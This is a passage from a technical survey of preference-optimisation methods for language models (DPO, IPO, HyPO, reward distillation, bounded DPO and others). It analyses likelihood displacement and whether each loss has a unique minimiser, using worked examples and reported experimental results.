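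DPO did worst on competitive programming. Xu and colleagues trained the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on pairs of correct and incorrect programs. After one epoch of DPO, it solved none of the test problems and produced many meaningless code fragments. It solved 15.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 22.4% after PPO. The fragments probably resembled neither the correct nor the incorrect programs, which suggests that probability had moved to responses outside the data.

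### How preferred responses lose probability

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this kind of movement likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as training that lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses. Neither DPO nor IPO penalises this directly, because both losses depend only on d.

However, the loss being indifferent doesn't explain why training can lower the winner's probability. With free logits and one pair per prompt, each small step raises the winner's logit and lowers the loser's, so the winner always gains probability. The explanation therefore has to involve shared weights.

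A model with one weight shows this. Suppose the answers are Never, No and Yes, with reference probabilities of 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10. Raising the weight by 1 changes their logits by −2, −1 and 1, as if moving the model along a scale from refusal to agreement. If the data rank No above Never, then d equals the change in the weight. At τ = 0.1, IPO has a unique minimiser, where the weight has risen by 5. This policy gives Yes a probability of 0.9996 and No a probability of 0.0004. With free logits, gradient descent on the same data would give No a probability of 0.99.

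Razin and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model answered with a single token indicating whether it agreed. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then trained it with DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer No over Never, the probability of No fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, on average over ten prompts, and Yes was among the tokens that gained probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer Yes over No, the probability of Yes fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the probability moved to variants of Yes with different capitalisation or spacing. They report similar results for IPO, so a finite target does not prevent displacement.

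Their theory explains which tokens gain. A language model turns the text so far into a vector h, the hidden embedding, and gives each token z a vector W_z. The token's logit is the inner product W_z·h. If training can adjust h freely, a gradient step moves it in the direction W₊ − W₋, where W₊ and W₋ are the vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens. This step changes each token's logit in proportion to W_z·(W₊ − W₋). In the one-weight model, the vectors are the numbers −2, −1 and 1, so the step that separates No from Never raises the logit of Yes most. Training also changes the token vectors, which by itself favours the preferred token, so displacement occurs only if the movement of h outweighs that effect.

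For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score, H₊·H₋ − ‖H₊‖², where H₊ and H₋ are the sums of the hidden embeddings along the preferred and rejected responses. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in low-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict this loss.

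Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues generated two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then used DPO to train the model to favour refusals over other responses. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the pairs did not compare refusals with harmful answers, and the loss did not determine the total probability of refusing. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores avoided the drop, which supports the explanation based on similarity.

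### Is displacement inevitable?

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an earlier argument that DPO must lower the probability of preferred responses. The argument uses the identity

Σ π_ref(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = −KL(π_ref ‖ π),

which is never positive. Any change to the policy thus lowers the average log-probability of responses drawn from π_ref. If the preferred responses have the same distribution as draws from π_ref, their average must fall as well. This is roughly the situation when developers first fine-tune the reference policy on the winning responses. But the argument doesn't apply to every dataset. When both responses in a pair come from π_ref, the winners are a selected group with a different distribution, and a policy can make them more likely on average.

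Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, offer an explanation based on gradients. For one record, the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the loser's probability is π(y_w)/π(y_l) times the size of the derivative with respect to the winner's. They argue that training therefore concentrates on suppressing the loser once its probability is small. But training adjusts weights rather than probabilities, and the derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities are equal and opposite, so the imbalance alone cannot make the winner less likely. They add that winners and losers often share tokens and patterns, which is closer to the explanation from shared weights.

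Their experiment is useful because it follows the whole course of training, whereas the theorem of Xu and colleagues concerns only the end point. A three-layer network chose among ten responses to each of four prompts. Eight of the responses appeared in the data, each with a starting probability of about 0.12, and the other two did not. The preferred responses gained probability at first but later lost it, and the unseen responses gained. Stopping early would have avoided much of this displacement, although it was not visible in the loss.

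*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) maps the DPO loss for a pair whose reference probabilities are 0.4 for the winner and 0.1 for the loser. The loss is lowest where the loser's probability is close to zero, almost regardless of the winner's. For example, at τ = 0.1, probabilities of 0.8 for the winner and 0.02 for the loser give a loss of 0.58, while 0.04 and 0.0001 give a lower loss of 0.49, even though the winner's probability has fallen to a tenth of its reference value. The paper reports the same tendency in a language model trained with DPO.

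*ACPO* (2026) tracks the implicit rewards τu(y) in models that process images and text. Under DPO, the reward of the preferred responses rose briefly and then declined to about 2, while that of the rejected responses fell to about −25. The paper calls this likelihood displacement. But the preferred responses' reward was still positive, so they were more likely on average than under π_ref. They had lost only part of an earlier gain, which does not count as displacement under Razin and colleagues' definition. Nearly all of the final margin of 27 came from suppressing the rejected responses.

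*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracks the probability of individual preferred responses over four epochs. Under DPO, 99.63% of those that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three. The figure was 4.21% under the paper's modified loss, which regularises a response more strongly as its probability falls. The persistence under DPO is expected when verdicts are unanimous, because the factor σ(−τd) in the gradient shrinks but never changes sign, so each record keeps pushing the shared weights to widen its margin. If the first steps on a record make its preferred response less likely, later steps will tend to do the same.

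## Changing the data or the loss so that one policy remains

When several policies minimise the loss, or DPO has no minimiser, developers can collect different comparisons or change the loss. Extra comparisons can link responses that the existing data leave unlinked, and label smoothing gives DPO a finite target when judges are unanimous. A penalty on the distance from π_ref can determine how much probability goes to responses that no judge saw. Each of these changes can leave the other problems unsolved, and with some methods the only minimiser is a policy that nobody would want to use.

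### Comparisons that join components

Suppose the comparison graph for a prompt has c components. A new comparison joins at most two of them, so connecting the graph takes at least c − 1 new pairs. For IPO, one verdict on each of these pairs makes the minimiser unique, but the minimiser then depends heavily on a few verdicts. If c is at least two, DPO needs at least c new wins, because each component needs at least one win over another component and at least one loss to another. When every component is already strongly connected, c wins that link the components in a ring are enough.

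For IPO, the choice of joining pair also affects the result. The earlier Bradley–Terry judges prefer y₁ to y₂ 80% of the time, y₂ to y₃ 80% of the time, and y₁ to y₃ 94% of the time. Suppose the data contain many comparisons of y₁ with y₂ but none involving y₃, π_ref is uniform and τ = 0.1. If the new comparisons pair y₃ with y₂, IPO's unique minimiser makes y₁ 403 times as likely as y₃. If they pair y₃ with y₁, it makes y₁ 82 times as likely. DPO gives the same policy either way, because Bradley–Terry score differences add up along a chain.

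This repair is practical when the model chooses from a short list of answers, but not when it can produce 10^470 different responses.

### A finite target for unanimous verdicts

Label smoothing treats every verdict as if it had a small probability ε of being wrong. For one record, the DPO loss becomes

−(1 − ε) log σ(τd) − ε log σ(−τd).

The derivative of the smoothed loss is zero when σ(τd) = 1 − ε, or τd = log((1 − ε)/ε). At a flip rate ε of 0.1, τd is log 9, or about 2.2. Smoothing also counts each recorded win as a fraction of a win in the other direction, so every component of the comparison graph becomes strongly connected. The smoothed loss therefore has a minimiser for any dataset, and exactly one if the graph is connected.

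A finite target can still be extreme. At τ = 0.1, a τd of 2.2 multiplies the reference odds of the winner against the loser by 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, while IPO multiplies them by 148. For DPO to match IPO, ε would have to be 0.38, which would treat the verdicts as only a little more reliable than chance.

Smoothing also introduces a bias that more data doesn't remove. With ε = 0.1, a true win rate of 80% counts as 74%, and at τ = 0.1 DPO multiplies the odds by 35,000 instead of a million. The smoothed rates also no longer follow the Bradley–Terry model. For the judges above they are 74%, 74% and 85%, but under that model the first two would imply 89% for the third. DPO's minimiser then depends on how often each pair appears, which it wouldn't with the original preferences. Adding a fixed number of artificial verdicts, such as one win in each direction for every compared pair, avoids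 a lasting bias because their share of the data shrinks as real verdicts accumulate.

Switching from DPO to IPO also bounds the gap, without any smoothing, but neither change constrains unseen responses.

### Choosing the minimiser closest to the reference policy

When minimisers exist but are not unique, choosing the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π_ref) gives a single policy. The data fix how the policy divides probability within each component of the comparison graph, so every minimiser is a mixture Σ w_k π_k, where π_k is the fixed distribution within component k and the weights w_k add up to one.

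An average of two such mixtures is another mixture, so the mixtures form a convex set. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is strictly convex in π, so at most one mixture minimises it. A minimiser exists if weights of zero are allowed, because the set of mixtures is then closed and bounded.

The weights have a simple formula. Let R_k be the total probability that π_ref gives to component k, and let K_k be the KL divergence of π_k from π_ref restricted to that component and rescaled. Then

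KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ w_k [log(w_k/R_k) + K_k],

which is smallest when w_k is proportional to R_k exp(−K_k). These weights are all positive, so the chosen policy is a genuine minimiser.

In the example with three equally likely responses and τ = 1, IPO splits the compared pair's probability 0.62 to 0.38. K is then 0.03 for the pair and zero for y₃, so their weights are proportional to 0.647 and 0.333, and the policy is (0.41, 0.25, 0.34). Gradient descent reaches a slightly different policy, and the difference grows as τ gets smaller. The last column below gives the rate at which y₃ would have to beat a draw from μ for each policy to be the intended one.

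| Rule | Policy at τ = 1 | Policy at τ = 0.1 | Win rate of y₃ (τ = 1, τ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from π_ref | (0.42, 0.25, 0.33) | (0.92, 0.006, 0.08) | 50%, 50% |
| Smallest KL(π ‖ π_ref) | (0.41, 0.25, 0.34) | (0.51, 0.003, 0.49) | 56%, 75% |
| Smallest KL(π_ref ‖ π) | (0.41, 0.25, 0.33) | (0.66, 0.004, 0.33) | 53%, 68% |

At τ = 0.1, choosing the policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π_ref) gives almost half the probability to y₃, a response that no judge saw. Making y₁ 148 times as likely as y₂ moves the pair far from π_ref, and giving the pair less total probability reduces the resulting divergence. This rule guarantees a unique policy, but it assumes that y₃ is about as good as a typical response from the trained policy. Minimising KL(π_ref ‖ π) instead gives a simpler rule, under which each component keeps the total probability it had under π_ref.

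### Penalising drift on the model's own samples

*The Importance of Online Data* explains theoretically why DPO needs better coverage than RLHF and proposes a loss that combines features of both. Its guarantee for DPO requires the global coverage condition from earlier, which bounds π(y)/π_ref(y) for every policy. For RLHF, it requires the ratio to be bounded only for policies with KL(π ‖ π_ref) below k, by a constant C_k that depends on k.

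RLHF keeps the KL divergence within such a limit if its reward model's outputs all lie between −R and R. For the optimal policy, KL(π ‖ π_ref) equals the average of r(y)/τ under π minus log Z. Jensen's inequality shows that log Z is at least the average of r(y)/τ under π_ref, so the divergence is at most 2R/τ. If the reward model has mean squared error ε on responses from π_ref, the policy's shortfall in J is then at most a constant times C_k√ε.

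DPO has no such limit. In the paper's earlier counterexample, if the implied rewards are slightly too low, probability moves to y₃, which has zero probability under π_ref, so the KL divergence is infinite. At τ = 0.1, rewards that are only 0.01 too low give y₃ a probability of 9.5%. In RLHF, the probability of y₃ stays at zero for any finite reward.

For language models, the local condition is hardly weaker than the global one. With R = 1 and τ = 0.1, the KL limit is 20. If π_ref gives some response a probability of e^(−100), a policy can give it 20% with a divergence of only about 19.5. C_k must therefore be at least 0.2e^100, about a fifth of what global coverage would require for that response. The paper notes that C_k can be exponentially large. A better argument for RLHF is that bounded rewards limit π(y)/π_ref(y) to e^(2R/τ) for the optimal policy, however rare y is. If the true rewards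 are also bounded by R, the proof works with this constant, which is about 5 × 10^8 here.

The paper's hybrid method, HyPO, minimises

DPO loss + λ KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The method computes the DPO loss on the fixed dataset and estimates the KL divergence from responses that the current model generates, which need no preference labels. The paper proves that a version with a hard limit on the KL divergence has the same kind of guarantee as RLHF, with C_k in place of the global constant.

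That theorem bounds the shortfall but does not show that a minimiser exists or is unique. Suppose y₁ beats y₂ in the only record and π_ref is uniform over three responses. The KL divergence stays finite as π(y₂) approaches zero. At τ = 0.05 and λ = 0.0001, the values the researchers used for summarisation, the combined loss keeps falling as d grows and the policy approaches (½, 0, ½). The penalty determines how much probability goes to y₃ but doesn't stop the gap between y₁ and y₂ from growing.

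The penalty is convex in the probabilities but not in the logits. The tabular DPO and IPO losses are convex in the logits but not always in the probabilities, so the sum may be convex in neither. For the same three responses with IPO at τ = 0.05, a penalty weight of about 235 gives two minimising policies, with d near 0.5 and near 10. Such a strong penalty is unrealistic, but the example shows that adding the divergence does not guarantee uniqueness.

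The researchers tested the method on TL;DR summaries with two sizes of Pythia, three random seeds each, and GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL(π ‖ π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The penalty clearly reduced drift, and win rates rose. But the KL divergence varied more across seeds with HyPO for both models (standard deviations of 2.3 against 1.3, and 4.2 against 3.1), so by this measure the penalty didn't make the runs more alike. Three seeds are too few to conclude much from that.

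They also fine-tuned the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. On the MT-Bench conversation test, the original model scored 8.10, DPO 7.75 and HyPO 8.09. HyPO also penalised long responses in this experiment, so the KL term may not be the only reason for its higher scores than DPO. Generating samples increased the time per epoch from 3 hours to 18 on the same eight processors. On summarisation, HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO, and the researchers suggest that PPO's separate reward model may generalise better.

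The paper also shows how shared features can replace missing comparisons. In its example, the features of y₂ are the average of those of y₁ and y₃, so u(y₁) − u(y₃) is twice u(y₁) − u(y₂), and comparing y₁ with y₂ determines the whole policy. The paper says that training would favour the unseen y₃, but the printed weights give y₁, y₂ and y₃ rewards of 10, 5.5 and 1, so training would favour y₁. Swapping the two weights gives the stated result. In a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, both DPO and online reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best response, although no comparison included it.

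### Distilling a reward model

Fisch and colleagues replace the verdicts with scores from a reward model r. Their distillation loss is

E[(r(y) − r(y′) − τ(u(y) − u(y′)))²],

averaged over pairs of responses that need no labels. They prove that every minimiser of this loss also maximises J for the reward r, provided π_ref can produce every response, the pairs cover every combination of responses, and r is finite. Since J has only one maximiser, the distilled policy is unique.

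A connected comparison graph is enough for this result. The targets all come from one function r, so they agree along every chain of comparisons and some policy has zero loss. For the same reason, the minimiser doesn't depend on how often each pair appears, whereas IPO's minimiser can. Fisch and colleagues describe IPO as the special case in which the winner's reward is 1 and the loser's is 0. The target for d is then 1/τ, which is the target IPO uses with τ/2 in place of τ.

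Developers can train a reward model on the preference data and then distil it into the policy using the same pairs. This gives every pair a finite target, but the comparison graph has the same components as before, so the loss still doesn't determine the total probability of each component. To fix those totals, developers have to sample other responses and score them too. The policy can then be poor even if the minimiser is unique, because its probabilities for unseen responses depend on how well the reward model generalises. On unanimous data, the size of the finite targets depends on how the reward model is regularised or when its training is stopped.

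To allow for errors in the reward model, Fisch and colleagues consider a set S of plausible rewards and maximise the worst case of

E_π[r(y)] − E_ref[r(y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

over the rewards in S, where the two averages are over responses from π and π_ref. For each reward this is strictly concave in π. The minimum of finitely many strictly concave functions is also strictly concave, so for a finite set exactly one policy is optimal.

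Their Theorem 2 identifies that policy as the one with the smallest KL(π_ref ‖ π) among the optimal policies for the individual rewards. The theorem requires S to contain all weighted averages of its members, which a finite list of different rewards does not. Suppose there are two equally likely responses, one reward model scores them 1 and 0, and the other scores them 0 and 1. The uniform policy has a worst case of zero, and every other policy has a lower one. But it is not optimal for either reward, and the optimal policies for the two rewards are equally far from π_ref.

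Fisch and colleagues also propose a pessimistic version of DPO, which needs no reward model:

DPO loss + γ KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The order of the arguments in KL(π_ref ‖ π) matters because, in this order, the penalty equals −Σ π_ref(y) log π(y) plus a constant. This is convex in the logits, flat only in the direction that adds the same amount to all of them, and grows without limit if the gap between any two logits does. Adding it to the tabular DPO loss with any positive weight γ therefore gives exactly one minimising policy, as long as π_ref gives every response positive probability. This holds for any dataset, including those with unanimous verdicts or a disconnected comparison graph.

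The derivative with respect to the logit of an unseen response is γ(π(y) − π_ref(y)). This is zero at the minimum, so the response keeps its reference probability. Adding the derivatives over a component shows that the component's total probability also stays at its reference value. If y₁ beats y₂ in the only record and π_ref is uniform over three responses, the minimiser at τ = γ = 0.1 is (0.666, 0.0006, 0.333), with d = 7.0. Reducing γ to 0.01 raises d to 33.7.

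This choice is cautious, but it leaves a language model little room to improve if every response has its own logit. If two responses each have a reference probability of e^(−100), their probabilities must still add up to 2e^(−100) after training, so the policy hardly changes. Any visible improvement has to come from weights shared between responses, and the uniqueness proof doesn't apply to that case.

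Fisch and colleagues tested distillation on versions of the TL;DR data in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the pairs. They report that distillation, especially with pessimism, performed about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased data and significantly better on biased data. This is evidence that distillation is more robust to misleading preferences, but the experiments didn't test whether separate runs reach the same policy.

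### Losses that depend on absolute probabilities

Bounded DPO, proposed by Cho and colleagues, stops the loss from approaching zero merely because the loser's probability does. It replaces π(y_l) with a mixture,

π_mix(y_l) = λπ(y_l) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l),

where λ is between 0 and 1, and leaves the rest of the DPO loss unchanged. The mixture cannot fall below (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l), so once the loser's probability is near zero, only a more likely winner can lower the loss much further.

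Cho and colleagues prove that, for a prompt with a single pair, the minimiser gives the winner probability 1 and the loser probability 0. This policy is unique, but it always repeats one recorded response and doesn't depend on τ. If π_ref gives that response probability e^(−100), the KL term subtracts 10 from J at τ = 0.1. A softmax model can approach this policy but never reach it.

The bounded DPO paper leaves several pairs per prompt to future work, but part of its result extends to them. If a policy gives unseen responses some probability, we can move some of it to the recorded responses by multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor above 1. This raises every ratio π(y_w)/π_mix(y_l), so the loss falls. Any minimiser of bounded DPO must therefore give the recorded responses a total probability of 1, whichever responses were preferred, whereas DPO leaves that total free.

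A second theorem bounds the winner's probability during training. If training starts at π_ref and every step lowers the loss on the single pair, this probability never falls below (1 − λ)π_ref(y_w). At the recommended λ = 0.5, likelihood displacement can therefore reduce it to no less than half its starting value. The bound holds because the ratio π(y_w)/π_mix(y_l) can't fall below its starting value of π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l), and π_mix(y_l) is at least (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l).

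Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. Bounded DPO raised the probability of the preferred responses while keeping the policy close to π_ref. Adding the winner's negative log-likelihood to the DPO loss pushed that probability towards 100%. On a single pair, both losses are lowest at the same deterministic policy, so bounded DPO must have stayed closer to π_ref because it approaches that policy slowly.

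In their main experiments, it scored 27.2 on the IFEval test of instruction following, compared with 25.3 for DPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 74.3 and DPO scored 72.7. They ran each configuration once, so some of these differences could be noise.

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, aim for a different policy. They call a policy optimal if

P(y beats y′) = π(y)/(π(y) + π(y′)),

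so a response that wins two comparisons out of three is twice as likely as its rival. The first of their two losses is

E[log(1 + π(y_l)/π(y_w))] + λ KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The first term is the DPO loss with τ = 1 and a constant in place of π_ref. With λ = 0, a unique minimiser therefore requires a connected graph and strongly connected wins, as in DPO. With a positive λ, the proof for pessimistic DPO applies unchanged, so the tabular minimiser is unique for any data and unseen responses keep their reference probabilities.

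Hu and colleagues prove that, when judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, the minimiser moves from the judges' optimal policy to π_ref as λ goes from zero to infinity. They also prove that training leaves π_ref unchanged on prompts where it is already optimal. DPO can change π_ref even on those prompts. If π_ref makes y₁ four times as likely as y₂, which matches judges who prefer y₁ 80% of the time, DPO at τ = 1 makes y₁ 16 times as likely. Hu and colleagues count this as a fault, but the resulting policy does maximise J, which adds the reward to the preference already in π_ref.

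Without the KL penalty, their optimal policy would be useless for a language model. Suppose 10^50 sensible responses have a reward of 0 and the other 10^470 sequences, which are nonsense, have a reward of −20. A nonsense sequence would then beat a sensible response in about two of every billion comparisons. Nonsense sequences would still be about 10^411 times as likely in total, because there are so many more of them. The penalty prevents this by keeping the model close to π_ref on everything that judges didn't compare.

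The second loss fits π(y_w)/(π(y_w) + π(y_l)) by least squares to λp_ref + (1 − λ), where p_ref is the same fraction computed from π_ref. If π_ref makes both responses equally likely and λ = 0.2, the target for a unanimous pair is 0.9, so the winner becomes nine times as likely as the loser. The gap stays finite, but the loss depends only on probability ratios within pairs, so it leaves unseen responses unconstrained. The loss is also not convex in the logits, so a connected graph doesn't guarantee a unique minimiser when the targets conflict, and Hu and colleagues don't prove uniqueness.

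They compared this second loss with DPO and IPO on AlpacaEval 2, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The length-adjusted win rates were 20.3% for their loss, 16.7% for DPO and 13.3% for IPO. Without the adjustment, their loss and DPO both had a win rate of 14.6%, so the advantage of their loss over DPO was that it won as often with shorter responses.
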